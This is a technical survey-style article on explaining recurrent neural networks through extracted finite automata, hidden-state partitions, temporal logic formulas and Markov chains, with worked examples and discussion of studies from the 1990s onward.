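# Explaining Recurrent Neural Networks Beyond Finite Automata: State Partitions, Temporal Logic and Other Formal Descriptions

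## Recurrent networks, finite automata and the limits of automaton extraction

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks to recognise speech, predict time series and control robots. The rule a trained network follows lies in its weights, often many thousands of real numbers, and nobody can read it off them directly. Since about 1990 researchers have therefore tried to translate trained networks into formal descriptions that a person or a program can inspect, a practice called extraction. Their usual target has been the finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads symbols. Others have proposed weighted automata, temporal logic formulas, grammars, programs and maps of the network's fixed points, in many cases because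 finite automata had proved inadequate for their purposes in some particular way.

### Two kinds of state machine

The simplest recurrent network to explain is one that accepts or rejects strings. This recurrent acceptor has an initial hidden state h₀, an update rule g and a readout f. Given a string x₁…xₙ, it computes hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) for each symbol in turn and accepts the string if f(hₙ) is "accept". The strings it accepts make up its language. In the oldest common design, the Elman network, the update rule is g(h, x) = tanh(W_h h + W_x x + b), where the matrices W_h and W_x and the vector b are learned in training. Newer designs such as the LSTM and the GRU add gates, which are learned multipliers that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

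A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a table that gives one next state for each pair of state and symbol. It runs the same way as the network. In *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, Marzouk (2020) covers both with a single definition of a "sequential machine", which has an alphabet, a set of states, an initial state, a transition function and an output function. The machine can be a recurrent network if its states are all the vectors of d real numbers, and it is a DFA if it has finitely many states and two possible outputs.

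A recurrent network running on a physical computer has finitely many states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a network with D hidden units, each stored in k bits, is equivalent to an automaton with 2^(kD) states. For 50 units at 32 bits each, that is 2^1600 states, a number with 482 digits. So an exact automaton always exists, and the practical question is whether there is a small one.

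For example, a finite automaton with three states can recognise the strings over the alphabet {a, b, c} in which every a is immediately followed by b.

| State | after a | after b | after c | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready (start) | Waiting | Ready | Ready | yes |
| Waiting for b | Dead | Ready | Dead | no |
| Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead | no |

The string cabab takes the automaton through Ready, Waiting, Ready, Waiting and Ready, so the automaton accepts it. The string abacb leads to Waiting, Ready, Waiting, Dead and Dead, because the second a is followed by c instead of b, and the final b can't take the automaton out of Dead. The automaton rejects a string that ends in a, such as ca, because it stops in Waiting, but would accept the same string with one more b at the end.

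No smaller automaton recognises this language. Two prefixes are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same verdict for both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk sets out, states that a language is regular (some DFA recognises it) exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest DFA then has one state per class and is unique up to state names. In the example, the empty continuation separates Ready from the other two states. The continuation b separates Waiting from Dead, since ab belongs to the language and acb does not.

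A recurrent network with two hidden units, w and d, can do the same job. Both start at 0. At each symbol, w becomes 1 if the symbol is a, and 0 otherwise. At the same time, using the old values of w and d, the network sets d to 1 if 2d + w, minus 1 when the symbol is b, exceeds ½, and to 0 otherwise. The readout accepts when both units are 0. Here (0, 0) corresponds to Ready and (1, 0) to Waiting, while (0, 1) and (1, 1) both correspond to Dead and differ only in whether the last symbol was an a. The network therefore has four hidden states, while the minimal automaton has three. Trained networks have smooth activation functions, so the vectors for different prefixes scatter, and whoever extracts an automaton must decide which vectors count as the same state.

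### Clustering the hidden states

The methods of the 1990s made that decision by dividing up the space of hidden states. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduces them to a common recipe:

1. Divide the hidden-state space into a finite number of cells.
2. Feed the network strings, and record which cell leads to which under each symbol and what the network outputs there.
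3. Write the recorded transitions down as an automaton.
4. Minimise the automaton.

Recording the transitions was the main advance. A little earlier, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, and separately Elman, had grouped hidden vectors by similarity. In networks trained on a small grammar, they sometimes found groups that matched the grammar's states. But grouping alone does not show how the network moves from one group to the next, as Elman noticed.

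Jacobsson describes a 1991 algorithm by Giles and colleagues that divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. For N units this gives q^N cells, of which a network typically visits only a few. The algorithm starts from the initial hidden state, tries every symbol, and does the same from each new cell it reaches. The first vector to land in a cell represents the whole cell, and the search does not continue past a cell it has already visited, so the resulting automaton is deterministic. Giles and colleagues recommended starting with q = 2 and raising q until the automaton classified the whole training set correctly. On the two-unit network above, q = 2 puts each hidden state in its own cell, and minimisation then merges the two dead states and returns the three-state table.

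Merging two hidden vectors into one automaton state is safe when they are identical, because any further symbol takes both to the same next vector. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) relies on this to build an automaton from the hidden vectors of a network that tracks parity, that is, whether a stream has so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. But two vectors that are merely close may share a cell and then move to different cells under the same symbol, which makes a deterministic network look random at the level of cells.

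Scale is the other difficulty. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) notes that Omlin and Giles demonstrated the grid on networks with 8 hidden values. Networks in practical use had hundreds or thousands. With 100 units, even q = 2 allows 2^100 cells. Clustering algorithms such as k-means, which sort sampled vectors into k groups, keep the number down, but the user must pick k beforehand. Neither approach can detect during extraction that its cells are too coarse, and how best to choose them became a separate research question.

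### Querying the network

Weiss and colleagues instead used the network to answer the queries of L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a DFA from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

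On the running example, L* begins with the empty string and the three one-symbol strings. The network rejects a and accepts the others, so the algorithm creates an accepting state and a rejecting one. It then tries aa, ab and ac, of which the network accepts only ab. From these answers it builds a two-state automaton in which a leads to the rejecting state, b leads to the accepting state, and c changes nothing. This automaton wrongly accepts acb. Given this counterexample, L* compares the prefixes a and ac, which it had assigned to the same state. The network accepts ab but rejects acb, so the two prefixes need separate states. L* then proposes the correct automaton, which has three states.

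L* is fast because it can choose its own test strings. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a fixed list of examples is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. L*, however, runs in time polynomial in the number of states, provided it gets correct answers to its queries.

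Membership queries can be answered by running the network, but equivalence queries are difficult because there are infinitely many strings to compare. According to Bollig, Leucker and Neider's *A Survey of Model Learning Techniques for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), most extraction methods build on Angluin's approach and differ in how they check equivalence. Some researchers test random strings and accept a statistical guarantee. Weiss and colleagues build a second automaton from a partition of the hidden-state space, which starts as a single cell, and explore it in parallel with the automaton from L*. When the two automata disagree on a string, they run the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong, they return a counterexample to L*. If the partition is wrong, they split one cell in two and restart the comparison.

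This procedure adds a state to the final automaton only when a concrete input to the network justifies it, so a bad partition cannot add spurious states. However, extraction stops when the two automata agree with each other, and Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that both can still differ from the network. For some networks, the two automata do not agree in any reasonable time, and the automaton grows past 30,000 states. The researchers then limit the time or size and keep the last proposal from L*.

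The counterexamples also revealed errors in the networks themselves. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks that had reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data for simple languages. Some of these networks had not learned the intended language, and the search for counterexamples produced strings, absent from both sets, that they misclassified.

### The case for automata and the case against

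When a network's language is regular, its minimal DFA gives the network's output on every string. That DFA is unique, so comparing the minimal DFAs extracted from two networks shows whether the networks compute the same language. Marzouk notes that checking whether two DFAs are equivalent takes polynomial time. Searching a finite graph shows whether a DFA accepts any string at all. For recurrent networks, this question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every network. Bollig (2026) devotes a section of *Verification of Neural Networks* to this result.

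*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes a method that uses recurrent networks trained on real data to build transducers, which are automata that write an output string as they read their input. The paper interprets the method's success as support for the idea that the networks organise their hidden states much as an automaton would. It also reports that several groups have found it far harder to extract accurate automata from gated networks such as LSTMs.

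The most common objection to extracted automata is their size. Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, complain that extraction tends to yield automata with hundreds of states and transitions. This is partly due to the formalism. A DFA that recognizes strings whose tenth symbol from the end is a must track which of the last ten symbols were a's, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states. For the twentieth symbol from the end, it needs more than a million. A formula for the same language in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "next" and "always", grows only in proportion to the distance from the end. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite the general result that LTL can be exponentially more compact than automata, but add that this compactness makes questions about a formula computationally harder to answer than the same questions about an automaton.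 An automaton can also be large because the network has learned a messy language, since even the minimal DFA must reproduce that language's irregularities.

Ghosh and Neider also object that an automaton describes how to compute a language, so the reader must still work out what the language is. For the running example, they instead use the LTL formula G(a → X b), "always, if a, then next b". A reader of the table must combine nine entries to learn the same thing. This is quick with three states but may be hopeless with three hundred. However, the objection does not hold for every language. "An even number of a's" has a two-state DFA that is about as direct as a description can be, and LTL cannot express it.

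Counting causes a deeper problem for extraction. Strings in the language aⁿbⁿ consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on each need a different number of b's to complete them, so no two are equivalent. The language therefore has infinitely many equivalence classes, and no DFA recognises it. Some recurrent networks, including LSTMs, can keep such a count in a hidden unit. An automaton extracted from such a network can be correct up to some n but must make errors beyond it. On a real machine, finite precision bounds the count, so an exact DFA for the network exists, but it needs a long chain of separate states to represent what a person would describe as counting.

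Finally, many networks take inputs other than symbols, usually vectors of floating-point numbers, as *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) observes. A transition table with one column per symbol cannot cover an infinite alphabet. In an example from Bollig, a typical requirement for a network in a control system is that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls back below it. One remedy is to convert the numbers into a few symbols first, as Giles, Lawrence and Tsoi did with financial data, but the automaton then depends on how they divided the numbers as well as on the network. Lattice automata, the subject of the 2025 paper, accept infinite alphabets directly.

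### Outputs, internal process and use

These complaints are of different kinds. Any explanation of a network, automaton or not, can be judged separately on whether it matches the network's outputs, whether it matches what happens inside the network, and whether a person can use it.

Behavioural agreement, or how well an automaton's outputs match the network's, is different from success at the task, though the two are easy to confuse. Jacobsson, following a taxonomy by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, distinguishes the accuracy of extracted rules on unseen examples from their fidelity, or how well they match the network. Giles and colleagues found that their automata sometimes generalised better than the networks they came from. In those cases, the automata were closer to the correct language but misdescribed the network on some strings. Agreement also depends on which strings are tested. Of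 the 59,049 strings of length ten over {a, b, c}, only 5,741 belong to the example language, so an automaton that rejects every string would agree with a perfect network on 90% of them while explaining nothing about how the network works.

Agreement on outputs does not establish mechanistic faithfulness, which is a match with the network's internal process. Ghosh and Neider explicitly set this aside and explain only what the network accepts. L* returns the same minimal DFA for any two networks that compute the same regular language, however different their hidden states. Jacobsson mentions successful networks, studied by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues in 1991, whose hidden vectors did not cluster into the states of the machine that generated the training strings. These networks had apparently found another correct way to represent the problem.

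Usability depends on the reader and the purpose, and researchers mostly use size as a proxy for it. Ghosh and Neider measure a formula's size by counting its distinct subformulas, and concede that interpretability has no agreed definition. An explanation can do very well on one of these questions and badly on another. The automaton with 2^1600 states reproduces every output of its network and every step between hidden states, but it is far too large for anyone to read. The formula G(a → X b) takes a few seconds to read and describes exactly what the two-unit network accepts, but a reader couldn't learn from it that the network has a unit d, or what d does.

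## Partitions of the hidden-state space

The grid and clustering methods of the 1990s both partitioned the hidden-state space into cells. A partition gives a valid machine only if each symbol moves all the vectors in a cell to the same next cell.

### The condition for a valid machine

Let φ be the function that assigns each hidden state to its cell. As before, g is the network's update rule and f its readout. The cells form a deterministic machine that matches the network if there is a transition table δ and an output table o such that, for every hidden state h that the network can reach and every symbol x,

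φ(g(h, x)) = δ(φ(h), x) and f(h) = o(φ(h)).

The first equation makes φ a homomorphism: updating the hidden state and then looking up its cell gives the same result as looking up the cell and then following the table. The second equation rules out cells that contain both accepting and rejecting vectors. If both hold, the partition is exact, and the machine accepts the same strings as the network, whatever their length. This is because the machine starts in the cell of h₀, and after each symbol its state is still the cell that contains the network's hidden state.

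Neither equation involves the distance between vectors. In the two-unit network for G(a → X b), the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 1) can share a cell because both are rejecting states and every symbol takes each of them to (0, 1) or (1, 1). Other vectors may be very close together and still need separate cells.

There is a coarsest exact partition, which every other exact partition subdivides. It groups two hidden states together if and only if every continuation of the input produces the same outputs from both, so its cells correspond to the states of the minimal automaton. A network that recognises a regular language without error therefore has a perfect map from its reachable hidden states to the states of the minimal automaton, although the cells may have awkward shapes.

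### One network, several machines

A network with a single hidden unit shows how much depends on the choice of partition. Its hidden state h starts at 0, its inputs are 0 and 1, and its update rule is h' = (h + x)/2. Each update shifts the binary digits of h one place to the right and puts the new symbol directly after the binary point. After the string 110, for example, h is 0.011 in binary, or 3/8. The hidden state is always at least 0 and less than 1, and its digits record the entire input in reverse, except for any initial 0s in the input.

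| Cuts | On input 0 | On input 1 | What the machine tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | both cells go to low | both cells go to high | the last symbol |
| 3/4 | both cells go to low | high stays high; low goes to low or high | ambiguous |
| 1/2 and 3/4 | all cells go to low | low to middle, middle to high, high stays | how many 1s end the string, up to two |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | each cell moves down one, low stays | each cell moves up one, high stays | a score from 0 to 2 that rises with each 1 and falls with each 0 |

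The cut at 3/4 fails because the symbol 1 can send two hidden states in the low cell to different cells. The strings 0 and 1 leave the hidden state at 0 and 1/2, and another 1 moves these to 1/2 and 3/4. Adding a cut at 1/2 fixes this and gives a three-state machine. The hidden state is in the high cell exactly when the last two symbols were 1.

The network's readout determines which of these machines describe it. If the network accepts when h is at least 1/2, the two-state machine describes it completely, and the machine with cuts at 1/2 and 3/4 is also exact but has a redundant state. If the network accepts when h is at least 3/4, the cut at 1/2 still gives unambiguous transitions, but the high cell mixes accepting and rejecting vectors, so the network needs three states. The cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 also give a deterministic machine, but neither cut matches the threshold of either readout.

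The new state h' is at least θ exactly when the old state h is at least 2θ − x, so a cut at θ requires further cuts at 2θ and 2θ − 1, wherever these lie strictly between 0 and 1. A readout threshold of 3/4 therefore requires only one more cut, at 1/2. A threshold of 1/√2, or about 0.707, requires cuts at 0.414, 0.828, 0.657 and so on without ever repeating, because 1/√2 is irrational. A network with that threshold has no finite exact partition, and its language is not regular, although its update rule is unchanged.

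### Ways of choosing the cells

On this network, a grid of q equal intervals gives unambiguous transitions for every q, because doubling a multiple of 1/q gives another multiple of 1/q, up to a whole number. The grid can still produce the wrong automaton. Suppose the network accepts from 3/4 upwards, and someone follows the procedure of Giles and colleagues, raising q from 2 until the automaton classifies the training strings correctly. With q = 2, the first vector to reach the high cell is 1/2, which the network rejects, so the automaton rejects everything. With q = 3, the automaton is the one that keeps a score from 0 to 2, and it accepts when the score is 2. It classifies every string of up to three symbols correctly. If those are the training strings, the search stops there, but the automaton accepts 1101, which the network rejects because it does not end in two 1s. The smallest q that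 puts a cut at the network's acceptance threshold of 3/4 is 4.

The k-means algorithm would produce the same error here. It alternately assigns each sampled vector to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors. The hidden states for all strings of a given length are evenly spaced, so the boundaries between three clusters are at about 1/3 and 2/3. K-means groups vectors by their positions and ignores both the states that follow them and the network's outputs.

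Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how k-means performs on trained networks. They trained several types of network on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages over 0 and 1, until each network reached 100% accuracy on the training strings. For each type and grammar, they trained ten networks with different random initial hidden vectors and extracted an automaton from each network for every k from 3 to 15. On the simpler grammars, the automata became nearly perfect once k was large enough. The two hardest grammars require modular counting. One accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and the other accepts strings in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three. On these two grammars, extraction produced correct automata only from second-order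 networks, in which each symbol has its own weight matrix, and from a related design that also multiplies input and hidden state.

LSTMs and GRUs had learned the same training sets perfectly, so Wang and colleagues suggest that their states may not be spatially separate and that the gates do the work of telling them apart. If so, the exact partition exists, but its cells do not look like clusters. The study also shows how little a high accuracy can mean. For the language (10)*, automata from Elman networks came close to 100% accuracy on test strings, yet only about one in ten was correct. When the vectors in a cell moved to different cells, the researchers kept the more frequent transitions. This produces a usable automaton, but it also discards the evidence that the partition is not exact. (Another option is to keep the frequencies as transition probabilities, which gives a probabilistic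 automaton.)

Mixture models allow the cells to differ in size. They treat each vector as a draw from one of several overlapping clouds, each with its own centre, spread and frequency, and assign it to the most probable cloud. Das and Mozer built a similar idea into the network. Their design, DOLCE, assumes that the task requires a finite set of discrete states and that the hidden vector is one of these states blurred by noise from inaccurate weights. The network learns to recover the most probable state. This makes the network easier to describe, but it does not help explain a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

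Refinement on demand starts with very few cells and splits one only when the network's behavior requires it. Weiss and colleagues split a cell when their partition is wrong about a particular string. One can also start with the readout's division into accepting and rejecting vectors and split any cell whose vectors go to different cells under the same symbol. If this process stops, the resulting partition is the coarsest exact one. On the one-unit network, it stops after a single split at 1/2 when the threshold is 3/4, but it never stops when the threshold is 1/√2.

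The location of the split is harder to find from samples than from the weights. The hidden states 0 and 1/2 show that the low cell needs a split, but any cut between them would separate them, and a cut at 1/4 would put the string 10 on the wrong side. More samples gradually narrow the range where the cut could lie. An advantage of extractors that work from samples is that they can treat very different networks alike. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, apply one called CrySSMEx to a network trained on language prediction, without regard to its topology or weights. For networks made of linear pieces, the pieces can serve as cells with known boundaries.

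### Whether the observer creates the machine

All these methods assume that there is a finite machine to find. In *Fool's Gold* (NIPS 1993), Kolen argued that extraction can produce finite machines that are artefacts of the method. He started from the textbook criterion that two vectors represent the same state if they lead to identical outputs on all future inputs, whereas clustering groups vectors by how close they are now.

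To show that the difference matters, Kolen built a network of three tanh units that runs without input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves. Dividing the space into smaller cells only delays when the extracted machine's transitions start to look random.

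One of his simpler examples is the rule x → 2x mod 1, which reverses the halving rule of the one-unit network. It doubles the distance between neighbouring points at every step, so an interval of width 0.01 covers the whole range from 0 to 1 after seven steps. No finite partition into two or more intervals can be exact for such a rule. The halving rule allowed so many exact partitions because it brings neighbouring points closer.

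Kolen's other objection concerns the choice of cells, and he developed it with Jordan Pollack under the name "the observers' paradox". *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (Kolen and Pollack, 1993) describes a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks its position at regular intervals and writes r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one because the dot spends equal time on both sides. Across wheels of all speeds, the observer collects sentences with n r's and about n l's for every n. That language is context-free, and as with aⁿbⁿ, no finite automaton recognises it. If the observer divides the same circles into three regions instead, the sentences consist of three runs of nearly equal length, and their language is context-sensitive but not context-free. Kolen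 and Pollack conclude that computational complexity is not an intrinsic property of a physical system, and Kolen attributes the apparent equivalence between networks and finite automata to "the researcher's bias".

A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, so the infinite language in the wheel example comes from pooling many wheels. Kolen and Pollack answer this objection with a single system whose speed drifts chaotically and which produces the same two languages. The example still applies only partly to acceptors, because the observer of a wheel also chooses the output, whereas a network trained to accept or reject strings has its own readout. A one-unit network with a threshold at 3/4 accepts the same language whoever observes it, and that language determines its coarsest exact partition. The observer has a real choice if the network has no discrete output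 or if the partition need not be exact. The three-cell grid above is an inexact partition. It exposed a real regularity in the update rule, but that regularity came from the choice of q, not from anything the network was computing.

Kolen's sensitivity objection is more serious, since it applies even when the output is fixed: neighbouring vectors within a single trained network can drift apart. Wang and colleagues respond that extraction from second-order networks is relatively stable even if the hidden layer starts from random values. That shows that different training runs lead to similar automata, but it does not test whether neighbouring vectors drift apart within one network.

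### Noise and the minimal automaton

Casey (1996) gives extraction a firmer mathematical basis in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, which proves that a network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton for that computation. A corollary states that a finite-dimensional network with noise in its state variables can perform no algorithmic computations other than finite-state ones. Casey later published a *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, because his proof of the corollary had relied on more than the theorem stated. Maass and Orponen support the conclusion in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, which shows that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analogue models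 of computation, including noisy neural networks, to the power of finite automata.

The argument behind such results starts with two prefixes that need different answers on some continuation. If noise could take both to the same vector, the network would give them the same answer on that continuation and get one of them wrong. So a reliable network must keep the regions for such prefixes far enough apart that noise cannot take both to the same vector, and a bounded space has room for only finitely many regions with gaps of a given size. With noise of up to 0.01 in either direction, the interval from 0 to 1 has room for about 50.

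By this standard, even the two-state machine of the one-unit network is fragile. The string 1 leaves h at exactly 1/2, and the string 1110 leaves it at 7/16. Longer runs of 1s before the 0 bring h closer to 1/2, so slight noise can change the answer. Changing the rule slightly, to h' = (h + 2x)/3, solves the problem, because h is then below 1/3 after a 0 and at least 2/3 after a 1. Each update divides the earlier errors by three, so errors of up to 0.1 at every step add up to at most 0.15, which is too little to carry h across 1/2. A clustering algorithm would easily find the two groups.

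Casey's theorem limits how much of the state structure an observer can invent. If a network reliably computes a regular language, its hidden space contains the states of the minimal automaton. The theorem gives no method for finding these states, and their number, though finite, may be large, since the room for them grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. The theorem also applies only to networks that actually perform the computation, and a trained network that has only passed a test on sampled strings may be computing something else.

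### Comparing trained networks with the minimal automaton

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, examined how closely ordinary trained networks follow the minimal automaton. They generated about 500 regular languages from random regular expressions, with minimal automata of up to 14 states, and trained a network on each. They began with the correct automaton rather than extracting one from the network. They ran the network and the minimal automaton on the same strings and trained a decoder, a classifier that predicts the automaton's current state from the network's hidden vector.

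They tried two linear decoders (multinomial logistic regression and a linear support vector machine) and two nonlinear ones (a support vector machine with a radial kernel and multilayer perceptrons of several sizes). The nonlinear decoders were no more accurate than the linear ones, so curved boundaries between the cells gave no improvement over flat ones. Accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew larger.

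The researchers suspected that the networks had merged some of the automaton's states. To find out which, they used a greedy algorithm that tries every way of merging two states, keeps the merger that gives the highest decoding accuracy, and repeats until two states are left. The number of mergers is the coarseness of the resulting automaton. Since any classifier does better with fewer classes to choose from, they compared the greedy mergers with random ones, and the greedy mergers gave clearly higher accuracy. For most automata, a few mergers were enough for high accuracy. Networks with different numbers of hidden units led to the same first few mergers.

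Michalenko and colleagues use two measures, decoding accuracy and transitional accuracy. Let h be the network's hidden state, g its update function, f the decoder, α the function that merges states, q the automaton's true state and δ its transition table. Decoding accuracy is the proportion of steps at which α(f(h)) = α(q), so it measures how often the decoder finds the correct merged state. Transitional accuracy is the proportion of steps at which α(f(g(h, x))) = α(δ(f(h), x)), where x is the input symbol. The left side updates the network and then decodes the result, while the right side decodes h and then follows the automaton. Transitional accuracy was also high after a few mergers.

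This is close to a statistical version of the homomorphism condition, with two differences. First, the second route starts from the unmerged state f(h), which contains more information than the merged machine would have, so a high score does not show that the merged cells have unambiguous transitions. Second, the score is an average over steps. The researchers use 90% decoding accuracy as one of their benchmarks, but if a decoder were wrong at 10% of steps, independently of one another, only 12% of strings of length 20 would have no mismatches.

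The mergers often make intuitive sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the algorithm soon merges two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, it merges states that represent the same position in the string. Michalenko and colleagues conclude that a network represents an abstraction of the minimal automaton, which accepts every string the automaton accepts and possibly others.

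That conclusion conflicts with the definition of a minimal automaton, in which some continuation separates any two distinct states. A network that gives both states the same hidden vector must therefore misclassify at least one string. If the network makes no such error, the vectors differ and the decoder has failed to distinguish them.

In one of the paper's examples, the language consists of strings with an optional opening block of at least three digits from 4 to 6, then a single 3, then at least one more digit from 4 to 6. So 34 and 44435 belong to it, and 444 does not. The minimal automaton has two states that loop on the digits 4 to 6, one reached after a long enough opening block and the other after the 3 and at least one further digit. The network appears to have merged these two states. But the automaton rejects strings that end in the first and accepts strings that end in the second,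 so a network that could not distinguish them would have to give 444 and 34 the same answer.

A network could merge the two states and still classify all the training data correctly, although it would also accept 444 and 3434. Michalenko and colleagues made their negative examples by swapping or shuffling the characters of accepted strings. Every accepted string in this language contains exactly one 3, so every negative example does too. In the data, a 3 is therefore still to come whenever the automaton is in the first state, but never when it is in the second, so no continuation follows both.

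The networks may not have done this. The researchers report that even a nonlinear decoder with more parameters than it needed never fitted the training vectors without error, which suggests that some vectors for different states practically coincide, as they would if the network had merged those states. But the decoder could also have failed because its training stopped too early. Running the network on 444 would settle this case. If the network accepts 444, it has learned a different language and should be compared with the minimal automaton of that language. If it rejects 444, its hidden state contains the distinction, but the decoders did not find it.

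### How states merge during training

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* tracks the merging of states during training on streaming parity, a task whose training data do distinguish the states. The data are all strings of up to ten symbols. The network has 100 hidden units and starts from small random weights. After each pass through the data, the researchers extract an automaton, counting two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them is less than a hundredth of the vectors' standard deviation.

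The automaton starts with only a few states, which have arbitrary outputs. It then grows into a complete tree with a separate state for each training string, which amounts to memorising the answers. Once the training error reaches zero, states begin to merge. When enough have merged for every transition to lead back to an existing state, the error on longer strings drops suddenly and simultaneously for all lengths tested, up to 10,000 symbols. The average distance between the vectors never decreases during this process, so they do not contract as a whole.

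The paper explains merging by the continuity of the network. Suppose that two nearby hidden vectors need the same answers and that the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other vector towards it then also improves the other's answers, so gradient descent tends to pull them together. For two nearby vectors considered in isolation, the researchers derive the squared distance at the end of training:

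d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B² is proportional to the average squared difference between the correct answers for the two vectors, over all the continuations in the data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations and with how sharply the outputs initially change between the two vectors. The final distance is zero only if B is zero and A is negative. So two states merge only if their correct answers match on every continuation in the data, there is enough data, and the initial weights are small enough.

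The experiment supported this. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged agreed on every future output, as a valid machine requires. With too little data or larger initial weights, the network kept its tree and did no better than chance on strings of length 100. The change between the two outcomes was abrupt. The researchers found similar behaviour with tanh units and on randomly generated tasks with up to seven states. However, their formula covers only the two vectors and leaves out regularisation, noise and any effect of other states.

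The reverse does not hold, because many pairs with identical future outputs never merged. Pairs involving a short string stayed apart, as the theory predicts, and so did some longer ones, perhaps because they never came close during training. The final automaton for parity therefore had far more states than the two it needs, and a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to two. Another network trained on the same task may well have different redundant states and a different exact partition of its hidden space, and still have the same two-state automaton as its coarsest description.

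## Markov chains, weighted automata and belief states

If one symbol takes the vectors in a cell to several different cells, a table with a single next cell per symbol omits some of the network's behaviour. Recording how often each transition occurs omits less. For example, in the one-unit network with the update rule h' = (h + x)/2 and a single cut at 3/4, some hidden states in the low cell stay there on input 1 and others move to the high cell.

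Suppose the inputs are fair coin flips, so that in the long run h is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An input of 1 takes h into the high cell if h was at least 1/2, which is true in the top third of the low cell. Counting transitions therefore shows that, from the low cell, a 1 leads to the high cell with probability 1/3 and leaves h in the low cell with probability 2/3. All other transitions are certain. With these probabilities, the two-state machine is a probabilistic automaton. If the observer ignores the input symbols and counts only which cell follows which, the result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. This chain moves from low to high with probability 1/6 and from high to low with probability 1/2. It correctly implies that the network spends a quarter of its time in the high cell.

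The probabilistic automaton gives wrong probabilities over several steps. After a 0 and two 1s, the network is always in the high cell, but the automaton gives this a probability of only 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. After a 0 and a single 1, the network is never in the high cell, but the automaton gives this a probability of 1/3. The next cell depends on where h lies within the low cell, which the automaton does not record. For the cells to form a true Markov chain under random input, all vectors in a cell must have the same probability of moving to each other cell. Here, vectors below 1/2 cannot reach the high cell in one step, while those between 1/2 and 3/4 reach it half the time.

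The probabilities also depend on the distribution of inputs. If 1s arrive with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the 1/3 in the table becomes 9/19, or about 0.47, although the network has not changed. Any probabilistic description obtained by counting therefore describes a network on a particular distribution of inputs.

### Markov chains from trained networks

*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) builds Markov chains for networks far too large for the methods of the 1990s. It runs the training data through the network and records every hidden vector. It then uses principal component analysis to find the k directions in which the vectors vary most and divides each direction into m equal intervals, which splits the space into a grid of cells. The probability of a transition is its share of all the recorded moves out of a cell. The chain ignores input symbols, so it describes which hidden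 states tend to follow one another on the training data, but not how the network responds to a particular input.

They applied this to two classifiers of handwritten digits, whose hidden vectors each have 128 numbers, and to two versions of Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech, whose hidden vectors have 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. They used 193,284 recordings for the speech recognisers. The size of the chain depends heavily on k and m. For the larger speech recogniser, two directions with five intervals each gave 26 states and 187 transitions, while six directions with 40 intervals each gave 15.8 million states and 38.3 million transitions.

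Du and colleagues use these chains to compare inputs and do not try to interpret the chains themselves. They define the similarity of two inputs as the number of cells both visit divided by the number that at least one visits. With three directions and five intervals, recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" have a similarity of 0.71. The main application is detecting adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. An adversarial input should take an unusual path for its label, so the detector compares each input's path with those of ordinary inputs that have the same label.

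The researchers score the detector by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. The best scores were 89% for speech and 97% for digits (the abstract calls the second figure accuracy). With the finest grid, which has 15.8 million cells, the score for speech fell to 50%, presumably because two recordings almost never visit the same cell. The best grid has to be found by trial. These results are weaker evidence for the Markov chain than they seem, because the similarity measure ignores the transition probabilities. It uses only the set of visited cells or, in a variant, the set of visited transitions.

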